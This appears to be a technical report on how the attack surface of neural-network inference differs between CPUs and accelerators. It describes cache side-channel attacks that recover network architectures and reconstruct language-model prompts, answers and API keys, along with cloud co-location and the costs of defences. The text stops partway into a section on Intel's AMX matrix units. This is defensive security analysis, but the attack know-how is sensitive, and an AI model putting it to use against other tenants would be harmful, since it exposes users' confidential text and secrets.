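# Running neural networks on CPUs or on accelerators: how the attack surfaces differ

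## How a neural network runs on a CPU and on an accelerator

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights by fitting the function to examples. Inference means computing the trained network's output for a given input, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence. A computer's central processing unit (CPU) can do all of inference with the same general-purpose instructions it uses to run a web browser, or it can pass the heavy arithmetic to an accelerator, a circuit built for that work. The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

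A CPU and an accelerator give the same output apart from rounding. They differ in speed, often by a lot, and in which caches, memories and privileged programs the model shares with other people's software. This sharing matters for security because an outsider can observe or corrupt a computation only through something that interacts with it, such as a shared cache, a driver, the network connection or the power cable. The attack surface is the set of all such points that a given attacker can reach.

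### The arithmetic

The smallest unit of the calculation is the neuron, which Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, write as

$$y = \text{Activation}\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right).$$

A neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that all read the same inputs. If each neuron's weights form one row of a matrix, the layer computes a matrix–vector product, adds the biases, and applies the activation function. The output vector of one layer is the input vector of the next, so inference is a chain of matrix multiplications with a little nonlinear work in between. Without that nonlinear work, a single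 layer could replace the whole chain. Image networks slide small grids of weights across a picture, but Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* that implementations usually turn this into matrix multiplication too.

Large language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of identical layers with two parts each. The attention part multiplies the vector for each piece of text by weight matrices to get a "query", a "key" and a "value". It compares the newest query with all the earlier keys and mixes the earlier values according to how well their keys match. The feed-forward part computes weighted sums and holds about two thirds of the weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The paper's table of models includes Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta that will serve as the example throughout. It has 8 billion weights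 of 16 bits each, which take up 16 GB. It has 32 layers, and a single feed-forward matrix in one layer measures 4,096 by 14,336, or about 59 million weights.

### One request, from text to text

A server with no accelerator can use llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. At start-up, the program loads the model's 16 GB of weights from disk into main memory. It then keeps running with the weights in memory, so no request has to wait for them to load.

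A user's prompt arrives over the network in encrypted packets, which the network card writes into main memory. The server software decrypts them on the CPU, and the prompt is then plain text in the program's memory. The tokenizer, a small piece of string-handling code on the CPU, splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with an integer ID from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. Each ID selects one row from a table of weights in main memory, and the 4,096 numbers in that row represent the token from then on.

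llama.cpp then computes the layers, using matrix routines built on the CPU's vector instructions, which multiply a handful of number pairs at a time. The weights move from main memory through the CPU's caches into its registers. Patel and Singh distinguish two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the program runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers together. Each weight that reaches the processor multiplies hundreds of vectors, and the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the program produces the answer one token at a time, and each weight multiplies a single vector before the next weight replaces it.

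Both phases store the keys and values in the KV cache, an area of main memory, so that the program doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. For Llama-3 8B, the cache takes up 537 MB at a context of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 131 KB per token. The program computes all of it from the prompt and the answer so far, so it should be kept as secret as the text itself.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, and looks up the token's integer ID in a decode table to get its text. According to *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026), this table is an array indexed by token ID in llama.cpp and a hash map in the Hugging Face tokenizer library, the other widespread implementation. The program sends the text to the user immediately,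 feeds the ID back into the model, and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end.

If the same server has a GPU card, the serving program also copies the weights at start-up from main memory to the card's own memory, through the driver (the privileged software that controls the card). The CPU still receives and tokenizes the prompt in main memory, using the same code, but the layers now run on the GPU. Potluri and Koushanfar, in *SoK*, divide the work under CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for its GPUs, into three tasks: copy the input from main memory to GPU memory, launch the computational kernels on the GPU, and copy the results back. A kernel here is a small program that thousands of GPU threads run in parallel, not an operating system kernel. The weights stream from GPU memory through the GPU's caches into its cores, and the KV cache is also in GPU memory.

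Very little data crosses between the host and the card for each new token. The host sends a four-byte ID, and what the card returns depends on the serving software. If the CPU picks the next token, the card has to return all the scores, about half a megabyte at 32 bits each; if the GPU picks it, the card can return just another four-byte ID. The CPU then looks up the ID in the decode table in main memory. Weiss and colleagues emphasize that this table sits on the CPU side, while the model's parameters typically stay on the GPU. The accelerator therefore runs the layers and little else, and the prompt and the answer still pass through the host's memory as plain text.

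### Why anyone bothers with an accelerator

Decoding makes strange demands on a processor. For each new token it must fetch every weight, do one multiplication and one addition with it, and move on. At two bytes per weight that is one arithmetic operation per byte. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a study of CPU inference, puts a modern CPU at about one trillion operations per second against about 50 GB per second from main memory, which means that the arithmetic units need 20 operations per byte to stay busy. They get one. (The 50 GB figure is low for a server, but no realistic correction closes a gap of 20.) And 16 GB of weights will not fit in any CPU's cache, so every token costs a complete trip through memory. With one request at a time, this gives a simple ceiling:

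$$\text{tokens per second} \;\le\; \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of weights}}.$$

For the 16 GB model, a bandwidth of 300 GB per second allows about 19 tokens per second, and 3,000 GB per second allows about 188. Real processors have bandwidths close to these two values. CPU bandwidth is calculated from the number of memory channels, at 8 bytes per transfer, and GPU bandwidth is taken from the manufacturer's specification.

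| Part | Bandwidth, GB/s | Ceiling for 16 GB, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop CPU, two channels of DDR5-5600 | 90 | 6 |
| Server CPU, eight channels of DDR5-4800 (Intel's fourth-generation Xeon) | 307 | 19 |
| Server CPU, twelve channels of DDR5-6400 (Intel's Xeon 6900P) | 614 | 38 |
| NVIDIA L4, a small data-centre GPU | 300 | 19 |
| NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer GPU | 936 | 58 |
| NVIDIA H100 in its SXM form | 3,350 | 209 |
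| NVIDIA B200 | about 8,000 | about 500 |

When serving one request at a time, a GPU decodes faster than a CPU mainly because its memory is faster. The L4's memory is no faster than the eight-channel Xeon's, so both have the same ceiling on decoding speed and the GPU loses most of its advantage. Its greater arithmetic capacity still helps in prefill.

Real systems vary widely in how close they come to the ceiling. *RUBATO* (2026), which estimates how many tokens common GPUs can produce within an 80-millisecond frame, takes 75% of peak bandwidth as a practical figure. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) measured 200 samples per second on an RTX 3090 with a 2.96 GB model, or 63% of the ceiling of 316. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights with a single request and found that an L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but an H100 only 27%. The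 paper attributes the gap to the time the CPU spends launching each kernel, which has little effect on a slow card but dominates on a fast one. Applying those fractions to the round numbers above reduces 19 to 15 and 188 to 51, so ten times the bandwidth gives only a little more than three times the speed.

The formula also leaves out the KV cache, which the processor must reread along with the weights for every token. The cache hardly matters at 4,000 tokens of context, but at 128,000 tokens Patel and Singh calculate that it takes up 17.2 GB for a model with the dimensions of Llama-3 8B, more than the weights. At 3,000 GB per second, this lowers the ceiling from 188 to about 90 tokens per second.

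Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the 16 GB of weights to about 4 GB and raises the eight-channel server's ceiling to roughly 77 tokens per second. This works only while memory is the bottleneck. *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on small edge devices, reports that arithmetic is the bottleneck on one board, the Nano, so smaller weights save little time there. It also reports a 7-billion-weight model that does not fit in the board's memory, so storage speed becomes the limit.

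A server with many users can process tokens from several requests in one pass through the layers. Each weight it fetches is then used in several multiplications, so total output rises well above the limit for serving one request at a time. Commercial services depend on this batching, which also means that many customers' prompts are in the memory of a single process at the same time.

A CPU is a real option for a model of this size, since nineteen tokens per second is faster than most people read. With Llama-3 70B, which takes up 140 GB, the same server could generate at most about two tokens per second, so an accelerator is almost certainly the better choice. A small network that fits entirely in the CPU's cache is not limited by memory bandwidth, and moving it to a GPU may gain nothing.

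### Four places to do the arithmetic

For security purposes, the choice between a CPU and an accelerator covers four options, because the distance between the arithmetic and the CPU determines what the two share.

A model that uses only ordinary CPU instructions, including vector instructions, runs like any other program. It needs no special driver, and it uses the same cores, caches and main memory as everything else on the machine.

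A matrix unit inside the CPU, such as the one that executes Intel's AMX instructions, is a dedicated circuit for multiplying small blocks of numbers. Programs control it with CPU instructions, and its data come from the same main memory through the CPU's caches. It therefore speeds up prefill and large batches but does little for single-request decoding, which is still limited by memory bandwidth.

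An accelerator on the same chip as the CPU has its own cores and driver but shares main memory with the CPU. *Microarchitectural Attacks in Heterogeneous Systems*, by Naghibijouybari, Koruyeh and Abu-Ghazaleh, gives integrated GPUs and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones as examples. The CPU and accelerator may also share a cache. *SLAC* (2026) demonstrates that attack code on the CPU can observe GPU inference through a shared cache on Apple's chips.

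An accelerator on a separate card, usually connected over the PCIe bus, has its own memory and cores. Most data-centre GPUs and many FPGA cards are of this kind. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture.

Writers disagree on what counts as a hardware implementation of a neural network. *An FPGA Accelerated Method for Training Feed-forward Neural Networks* (2020) divides hardware implementations into custom chips, FPGAs and analogue arrays, with no category for GPUs. By that definition a GPU program is software, which is defensible because it is code that can be edited. Consistent with this usage, Adiletta (2020), in *Optimization Techniques to Improve Inference Performance of a Forward Propagating Neural Network*, contrasts a "software implementation" on an Intel i7 with an FPGA. But *Learning on Hardware* (2021) counts GPUs, custom chips and FPGAs as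 hardware accelerators, and Potluri and Koushanfar even list plain CPUs among hardware implementations.

In this report, a software-only implementation runs inference entirely on a CPU's general-purpose instructions. A hardware-accelerated implementation runs the heavy arithmetic on circuits built for it, including GPUs and the matrix unit inside a CPU. Other papers may define "hardware" differently, so readers will need to check what each one includes.

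### The walls between programs

An operating system runs each program as a process with a private view of memory. Hardware tables translate every address the process uses into a physical one. The operating system's kernel, its privileged core, fills in those tables, so one process normally has no address for another's data. The one routine exception is when several processes use the same code library, because the kernel keeps a single read-only copy in memory and maps it into all of them.

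A container is a group of processes with its own file system, network settings and limits on processor time and memory. From the inside it looks like a separate computer, but all containers on a machine share the same kernel. A kernel bug that lets an attacker escape one container can therefore also give access to the others.

Each virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel on a simulated machine provided by a hypervisor, which divides the physical machine among the VMs. An attacker who controls one VM's kernel must also break the hypervisor to reach other VMs' data, and the hypervisor usually offers a much narrower interface than a full operating system.

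Programs separated by these boundaries can still share a cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data near the processor. On a typical CPU, the first two levels of cache belong to one core and all cores share the last level, so tenants in different containers or VMs generally use the same last-level cache. Under simultaneous multithreading (SMT), two programs run on one core at once and share the first level too. A program can't read another's cached data directly, but it can time its own memory accesses to work out which of its data the other program has pushed out of the cache, and cache attacks build on this information.

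Part of a GPU driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, where it allocates GPU memory, queues work and isolates the GPU's users from one another. Any process with permission to use the GPU can send requests to this code, so giving a container access to a GPU gives it another way to reach the host's kernel.

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write host memory without the CPU copying the data. Prompts and weights reach a GPU card this way. The page tables that confine processes do not apply to devices, so a separate unit, the IOMMU, limits which host addresses each device can reach. The IOMMU is essential with passthrough, where the hypervisor gives one VM direct and sole use of a physical device. Software inside that VM controls the device's memory transfers, and without the IOMMU it could use them to read or write memory belonging to the hypervisor or other VMs.

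### How to list what a deployment exposes

A usable entry in a list of exposures must include an asset, an attacker who wants it and a resource that connects the two, because without all three there is no exposure to fix. A general concern about "GPU security" or "cloud security" is too vague to act on.

Start with the assets. Horváth and colleagues name three parts of a deployed network that an adversary may try to acquire: the inputs, the architecture (how many layers there are, of what kind and size) and the trained parameters. For a language model the outputs belong on the list as well, since an answer often gives away the question. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, add integrity, because small changes to weights or inputs can drastically change a prediction, so correct results are an asset too. (They also count availability; a firm whose customers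 cannot tolerate an outage should add a line for it.)

The assets differ greatly in size. Through a leak of 1,000 bytes per second, an attacker could steal a thousand-word prompt in about six seconds and the architecture, which is a few dozen numbers, in less than one. The 16 GB of weights would take half a year. Lee and colleagues make the same comparison with cryptographic keys of 128 or 256 bits, and observe that many attacks on accelerators target high-level features such as the architecture instead of every weight. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker extract the weights. Every weight-extraction attack through power or electromagnetic measurements that Horváth and colleagues surveyed either recovered the architecture first or assumed that the attacker knew it, so an attacker can skip that step if the network is based on a published design.

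Attackers differ in what they can reach. A remote client can send requests and measure the replies. A co-tenant runs programs on the same machine. It may be another customer in a cloud, but Naghibijouybari and colleagues also include a downloaded app with normal permissions and a web page that uses the accelerator through the browser. The machine's operator controls the host's operating system or hypervisor. A person holding the device can attach probes to it or remove its memory. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) treats such physical access as a leading concern for cameras, drones and other equipment outside a data centre.

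An attacker can move between these categories. For example, a co-tenant who breaks out of a container and gains administrator rights on the host has in effect become the operator. Lee and colleagues point out that because the host sends work to the accelerator, an attacker with these rights can potentially read the data there without a sophisticated attack on the accelerator itself. Each entry should therefore record both the shared resource and the barrier that confines the attacker.

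It should also record who measured the attack, on which hardware, and how much the attacker knew beforehand. For the attacker's knowledge, Méndez Real and Salvador use the standard scale of black-box (the attacker can only query the network and see the outputs), gray-box (partial knowledge of the model) and white-box (complete knowledge). Many impressive recoveries of private inputs assume white-box knowledge.

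A lack of published attacks on a given accelerator may only mean that nobody has tried very hard to attack it. Potluri and Koushanfar found that 64% of the work on stealing models through hardware (attacks and defences together) dealt with hardware that computes serially, such as simple single-core processors, although parallel accelerators dominate real products.

### A firm with three options

Suppose a firm serves the 8-billion-weight model to paying customers. It trained the weights itself and wants to keep them secret, and the customers' prompts are confidential. It is considering three designs, all on servers that also run other tenants' programs.

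In design A, the model runs only on the CPU, in a container on a shared server. In design B, the model also runs in a container, but it computes on a slice of a GPU that several tenants share. The slice is either a partition with its own cores and memory or a share of time on the whole chip, depending on the provider. In design C, the firm rents a VM with a whole GPU passed through to it, while other customers' VMs run on the same server's CPU.

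The method produces this first list of connecting resources:

| Attacker | A: CPU, container | B: GPU slice, container | C: whole GPU, VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote client | Network interface, reply timing | Network interface, reply timing | Network interface, reply timing |
| Co-tenant | Host kernel, last-level cache, main memory chips, possibly a CPU core | All of A's, plus the GPU driver and whatever parts of the GPU the slices have in common | Hypervisor, last-level cache, main memory chips, possibly a CPU core; the GPU only before and after the rental |
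| Machine operator | Host kernel, all of main memory | All of A's, plus the driver and GPU memory | Hypervisor, all of main memory, control of the GPU between rentals |
| Person holding the machine | Memory modules, buses, power supply | All of A's, plus the card and its link to the host | All of A's, plus the card and its link to the host |

The table does not rank the designs. One shared cache with a working attack against it is a greater risk than several components that nobody has managed to exploit, so B is not necessarily the least secure design just because its entries are the longest. C has a private GPU, but its prompts are still in the host's main memory, where the tokenizer and the decode table operate in all three designs.

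## CPU-only inference and shared caches

When a model runs entirely on a CPU, a co-tenant can use the shared caches to find out which parts of memory the model has just accessed. In 2018, researchers used this kind of attack to find the layer sizes of image networks. It can also reveal most of a conversation with a language model, because the model looks up every token in a table and the position of the lookup identifies the token.

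### Hits, misses and sets

Caches store data in 64-byte units called lines. In *Cache Telepathy* (2018), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas attacked networks running on a four-core Intel Xeon with a typical cache layout. Each core has a private level-1 cache, with 32 KB for instructions and 32 KB for data, and a private 256 KB level-2 cache. All four cores share an 8 MB level-3 cache, the last level before main memory. Under SMT, two programs running on the same core share both its level-1 and level-2 caches.

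A core that needs data checks the cache levels in order. If one of them has the line (a hit), the data come from fast memory on the same chip. If none has it (a miss), the request goes to main memory, which is off the chip and slower. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) reports measurements of about 100 processor cycles for a hit and 370 for a miss. Any ordinary program can time its own reads precisely enough to tell a hit from a miss.

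A line can't go just anywhere in the cache. Its address assigns it to one small group of slots, called a set, and when the set is full a new line displaces an old one. An 8 MB cache with 16 slots per set has 8,192 sets, so a great many addresses compete for each of them, and two programs with no data in common can still push out each other's lines. On many CPUs the last level is also inclusive, which means that a line that leaves it must leave the private caches too. A program on one core can then evict lines from another core's private cache. (Intel's server chips since 2017 have a non-inclusive last level. That makes such attacks harder, though researchers have found ways around it.)

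### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the victim to share a page of physical memory. The attacker flushes one line of that page from every cache, using an instruction that needs no special privileges on common PC processors. After waiting while the victim runs, the attacker reads the line and times the read. If the read is fast, the victim has used the line since the flush and so brought it back into the cache. If it is slow, either the victim hasn't used the line or other data have since displaced it.

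Shared pages are common. Programs share code libraries and any data file that several of them map into memory, because the operating system keeps only one copy of each. Some systems also run deduplication, which searches memory for identical pages and merges them to save space. Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr (2025) note in *Memory Under Siege* that virtualised servers use deduplication too, so tenants can end up sharing a page without choosing to.

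Prime+Probe requires the attacker and victim to share a cache, but not a memory page. The attacker fills a cache set with its own lines, waits, and times reading them again. Slow reads mean that another program has put data into that set and displaced the attacker's. The result is much coarser than with a shared page, because the attacker learns only that some program used one of the many addresses that belong to the set, and that program may not be the victim. The attacker also has to work out beforehand which sets the victim's interesting data will occupy.

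### How a matrix library gives away layer sizes

Both techniques let the attacker count repeated operations, but neither reveals the numbers in a matrix. Fast matrix multiplication involves many repeated operations. A big matrix doesn't fit in the cache, so the library splits it into blocks that do and processes them in a loop.

Suppose the library uses blocks of 512 and the attacker counts four passes through the loop. The dimension $m$ then satisfies $\lceil m/512 \rceil = 4$. Three blocks cover a dimension of up to 1,536 and four cover up to 2,048, so $m$ lies between 1,537 and 2,048.

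OpenBLAS, an open-source matrix library, allows a better estimate. It doesn't leave a small remainder for the last pass but divides what is left evenly between the last two. A dimension of 1,800 becomes two full blocks of 512 and two of 388. If the time for a pass is proportional to the size of its block, a short pass takes about 75.8% as long as a full one, and the attacker can calculate

$$m = 2 \times 512 + 2 \times 0.758 \times 512 \approx 1{,}800.$$

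An error of one percentage point in the timing ratio shifts the estimate by about 10, so even imperfect measurements narrow the 512 candidates to a few dozen.

The library multiplies matrices using three nested loops, one for each dimension of the multiplication. Yan and colleagues tell the loops apart by watching calls to the routines that copy blocks into buffers and the routine that multiplies them. Each loop produces a characteristic pattern of calls, so the sequence reveals how many passes each loop makes. For one dimension, OpenBLAS copies the data in narrow strips, and counting them gives the dimension's size almost exactly. Comparing the timing of passes fails when a dimension is smaller than two blocks, because there is no full-sized pass to compare against, so the attacker learns only a range.

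The attacker then infers the network's structure from the matrices. In a fully connected network, the number of multiplications equals the number of layers, and the dimensions of the weight matrices give the numbers of neurons. Convolutional layers take more deduction, but the rules of network design help. For one layer of ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the measurement placed a dimension between 524 and 1,536. The previous layer had a dimension of about 3,100, and shrinking an image between layers can only divide this number by a perfect square. Only dividing by 4 gives a value inside the range, and the true value was 784.

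Yan and colleagues attacked OpenBLAS and Intel's closed-source MKL library. They deliberately kept the list of candidate architectures small by assuming that the attacker already knew the number and types of layers. This left 352 plausible variants for each of the 13 convolutional layers in the image network VGG-16, and 6 for each of its three fully connected layers. Those variants still give more than $10^{35}$ combinations, and an attacker would have to train a network for hours or days to test each one.

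| Network | Candidates before the attack | Left with OpenBLAS | Left with MKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | over $10^{35}$ | 16 | 64 |
| ResNet-50 | over $10^{46}$ | 512 | 6,144 |

MKL leaks less because it handles small matrices with a single loop, which gives the attacker fewer loop counts. Prime+Probe also recovered the loop counts from a matrix multiplication, but the results for whole networks come from Flush+Reload, on a workstation where attacker and victim ran under the same operating system.

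In the same year, Hong and colleagues described a related Flush+Reload attack in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks*. Their spy program monitored calls to functions in the machine-learning framework, one level above the matrix library. The framework calls different functions for different kinds of layer, so the order of the calls reveals the order of the layers. The attack reconstructed the structure of VGG-19 and ResNet-50 from a single inference.

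Neither attack recovered the weights. Mohammadi and colleagues credit *Cache Telepathy* with recovering parameters too, but Yan and colleagues claim to have recovered only the architecture and treat stealing the weights as a separate attack that could follow. Ordinary matrix code runs the same instructions over the same blocks whatever numbers they contain, so its cache use doesn't reveal the weights. (Intel's AMX matrix unit has timing differences of its own.) This kind of leak therefore does almost no harm to a firm that serves a model with a published design, but it could be serious for one that keeps its design secret.

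### From layer sizes to text

A language model takes the vector for each token from an embedding table, and the program reads only the row that belongs to that token. In Llama-3 8B, a row has 4,096 two-byte numbers and fills 128 cache lines, so a cache hit on a single line in the middle of a row identifies the token. The program also looks up each token of the answer in this table when it feeds that token back into the model.

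Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used this to reconstruct conversations on a desktop computer. llama.cpp and similar programs map the model file into memory instead of copying it, which makes loading faster. Any other program with read access to the file can map it too, and the operating system then gives both programs the same physical pages. The spy program needed no administrator rights and never sent the model a request. It repeatedly checked the whole table for cache hits and recorded the time of each.

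Timing matters because cache hits alone show which tokens were used but not their order. While the model generates its answer, it produces tokens one at a time at a steady rate, so the timing of the hits shows their order, and a hit that falls between two tokens is probably noise. In prefill, the program looks up all the prompt's tokens almost at once, so the timing doesn't show their order. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one language model to clean up the recovered answer and another to put the prompt's tokens in order, using that answer as a guide. They trained both on artificial traces, so they didn't need to record the victim's machine beforehand.

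Across five victim models, the average character-level match with the originals was 94.8% for recovered answers and 82.7% for recovered prompts. In tests with prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, the prompt match was only 32% to 34%, because the number of possible orderings grows quickly with prompt length.

Gao and colleagues also measure how close the reconstructed texts are in meaning to the originals, by comparing vectors that a language model computes from them. Even long prompts score at least 92%. But in a separate test, they reconstructed prompts from the recovered answer alone, with no cache data about the prompt, and still scored 91.5%, compared with 96.9% when they used that data. An answer usually makes the subject of the question obvious. The attack therefore reliably reveals what a long prompt is about, but it doesn't reliably recover the wording. For short prompts and for answers,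 it also recovers most of the wording.

Adiletta and Sunar attacked the same table with a narrower search. Their program repeatedly checked a chosen list of tokens and worked best with about 200. With a longer list, the program takes so long to return to each token that other data displace its cache line before the next check. In a single run, they recovered up to 40% of ordinary English text and 80% to 90% of an API key, a password one program uses to log in to another. More of a key leaks because the tokenizer splits its random letters and digits into pieces from a fairly small list.

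Recovering a complete key at the first attempt is harder than recovering most of one. Adiletta and Sunar report that watching the 250 most common tokens covers 86.3% of a key on average, but covers the entire key only 1.4% of the time. Watching 1,250 tokens raises the chance of complete coverage to 83.4%, but that is six times as many as their program could check reliably. An attacker can also wait for the key to appear again, which it probably will in a long programming session.

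### A GPU doesn't necessarily help

Moving the layers to a GPU usually doesn't prevent the attack. Gao and colleagues tested ten programs for running language models. The attack worked on all ten when they ran on the CPU alone and on nine when they also used a GPU, because those nine leave the embedding lookup on the CPU by default. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which did the lookup on the GPU, where a CPU cache attack can't observe it.

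The leak may be clearer with a GPU. For seven of the nine programs, the recovered answer was closer in meaning to the original when the GPU ran the layers. This is weak evidence, because the samples and most of the differences were small, but there is a plausible explanation. A CPU that reads the weights of a 16 GB model at 300 GB per second during decoding brings in enough data to replace the contents of a 30 MB cache every tenth of a millisecond. This can evict the cache line that leaks the information before the attacker checks it. When the GPU holds the weights in its own memory, they no longer pass through the CPU's cache.

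Adiletta and Sunar also ran their victim on a GPU. They suspect the attack works there through NVIDIA's unified memory, which keeps data consistent between CPU and GPU. The default that Gao and colleagues found is a simpler explanation, at least for llama.cpp and programs built on it.

Some models also access memory in ways that depend on the data. A mixture-of-experts model contains many feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how a program on the same CPU can estimate each expert's workload from that expert's use of the level-1 and level-2 caches, and can identify which experts ran by timing how quickly their memory pages reload. Software that skips inactive weights to save time has a similar weakness, which *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploits through page faults that the host can observe.

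The embedding attack, as Gao and colleagues carried it out, requires a lookup on the CPU and a table whose pages the attacker shares. It therefore doesn't work against a model that does its lookups on a separate GPU, or against a program that loads the weights into private memory with deduplication off. The firm in the example is also protected by having trained its own weights. Another tenant has no copy of the file to map, and deduplication can't merge pages unless that tenant has the same contents in memory. A firm that serves a downloaded model, or one it has fine-tuned without changing the embedding table, can't count on this protection.

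A system that is immune to the embedding attack can still leak text. Weiss and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks depend on special conditions, such as shared data or mixture-of-experts models. They instead attack the conversion of tokens back into text, which always runs on the CPU.

### Getting onto the same machine

All of these attacks require the attacker's program to be running already on the same machine as the victim's, and how hard that is to arrange depends on the kind of machine.

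On a personal computer, the attacker needs the user to install something. Gao and colleagues imagine a harmless-looking app from an official store, which is realistic enough because the app would do nothing that an operating system normally forbids. A web page gives the attacker less access. Hassan and colleagues list a Prime+Probe attack written in JavaScript that spied on activity in other browser tabs, but a web page has no flush instruction and can't map the model file, so the embedding attack doesn't carry over directly. On a shared company or university server, colleagues already have accounts, so they can run code without getting anyone to install it.

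In a public cloud, the provider decides which customers share a machine. Yan and colleagues assume that an attacker can still share one with a chosen victim, citing 2009 work in which Ristenpart and colleagues placed their virtual machines alongside chosen targets at Amazon. Clouds have grown a great deal since then, but such placement is still possible. In *Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Zhao and colleagues studied how Google's Cloud Run service distributes customers' programs across machines. By launching many instances, they shared a physical machine with 61% to 100% of a victim's instances in three data centres.

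A determined attacker with a modest budget should expect to reach the victim's machine in at least some clouds. The attacker must also share a cache with the victim and, for Flush+Reload, a memory page. Yan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues each took measurements on a single computer with one operating system and without a cloud's usual traffic. Design A in the example, a container on a shared server, comes closest to these conditions because all the server's tenants use one kernel. Virtual machines change the attacker's odds, especially for attacks that need shared pages.

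### What the defences stop and what they cost

The easiest measure is to stop sharing pages. llama.cpp has a start-up option that loads the weights into private memory instead of mapping the file. Gao and colleagues found that this increased loading time by 17%, which affects a server only at start-up, and used about 32% more memory when two or more copies of the program ran side by side. The operator must also switch off deduplication, which may otherwise merge the pages again. File permissions help without adding overhead, because a spy program can't map a model file it has no right to read. Gao and colleagues propose a more selective version, in which only approved programs may share the file's pages, but they found no local inference program that offers it.

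Private pages do not prevent Prime+Probe, but the embedding table is a poor target for it. The table of Llama-3 8B has about 16 million cache lines, so each set in a cache with 8,192 sets serves lines from roughly 2,000 different rows. Gao and colleagues mention this ambiguity, and the difficulty of finding out which rows belong to which set, as problems for future attackers. The matrix routines are easier to monitor, and Prime+Probe has already worked against them.

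Turning SMT off keeps other users' programs out of a core's level-1 and level-2 caches, but all cores still share the last-level cache, so the attacks of Yan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues would still work. Weiss and colleagues report a performance loss of 25% to 35%, a figure they take from an earlier source and did not measure on a language model. The loss may well be smaller for a server that mainly decodes, because memory bandwidth limits decoding speed and a second program on each core has little idle capacity to use. A less drastic option in recent Linux kernels is core scheduling, which leaves SMT on but lets only mutually trusted programs run on the same core at once.

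Cache partitioning reserves parts of the last-level cache for particular programs. Intel's version, Cache Allocation Technology, exists on Xeon server chips but usually not on consumer ones, where most local language models run. It limits where a program can place new lines, but the program can still hit lines in another program's portion. An attacker can therefore still detect accesses to a shared page, so Gao and colleagues seem too optimistic in expecting partitioning to stop Flush+Reload as well as the other kind of attack. Partitioning only makes sense together with private pages.

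Yan and colleagues expect the smaller cache to reduce speed somewhat and consider this worthwhile, but they don't measure the loss. They also note that the matrix library has to use smaller blocks to fit the remaining space. Prefill would slow down most. Decoding a 16 GB model would hardly slow down, because its weights don't fit in the cache anyway. On AMD's server chips, each group of cores (often eight) has its own last-level cache, so a provider that rents out whole groups can keep tenants from sharing one without any special feature.

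A more thorough approach removes the access pattern. Instead of fetching one row of the embedding table, the program can read every row and keep only the one it needs, so the cache accesses are the same for every token. For Llama-3 8B, the whole table is about 1.05 GB. Reading it at 307 GB per second takes 3.4 milliseconds, and a decoding step already takes about 50 milliseconds, so each token would take roughly 7% longer. This estimate is based only on bandwidth, and real code might be slower. Jo and colleagues also mention computing the vector from a hash of the token, which needs no lookup. Either change protects only the embedding step. The conversion back to text needs separate protection, and so does any optimisation that skips experts or weights depending on the input.

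To make the layer sizes harder to infer, Yan and colleagues suggest a slightly less optimized matrix routine, without the special treatment of the first pass that makes the counts so precise. They expect a tolerable slowdown but give no figure. Hiding the sizes completely would require no longer dividing the matrices into blocks, which would make large multiplications far too slow.

A dedicated machine removes the co-tenant and so prevents every attack in this section, as long as all the software on the machine is trustworthy. The cost depends almost entirely on how much of the machine the model can use. A firm whose small network needs 8 of a server's 64 cores would pay for eight times what it uses, which is why Yan and colleagues call the measure extreme. The 8-billion-weight model, however, takes up nearly all of the server's memory bandwidth at full speed. That leaves little to sell to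 anyone else, so the firm may end up paying for most of the machine anyway.

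## Matrix units built into the CPU

Most of Intel's server processors since 2023 have a matrix unit inside every core, so a model that nominally runs on the CPU alone may be using an accelerator. Programs control the unit through Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), and it powers down when idle. Another program on the same core can measure how long the unit takes to wake up and work out whether the model has used it recently.

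### How a program ends up using AMX

AMX gives each core eight extra registers called tiles. Each tile holds 1 KB, enough for 16 rows of 64 eight-bit integers or 32 sixteen-bit numbers. One instruction multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a third. With eight-bit integers, that takes 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 multiplications. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) gives the unit's peak speed as 1,024 multiplications per cycle, about eight times what the core's vector instructions can do.

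Developers rarely write AMX instructions by hand. They write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the matrix multiplications to a library such as Intel's oneDNN. The library checks which instructions the processor supports and picks its fastest routine for the number format. The same program can therefore use vector instructions on an old server and AMX on a new one. Converting the weights to a smaller format can also cause the library to use AMX.

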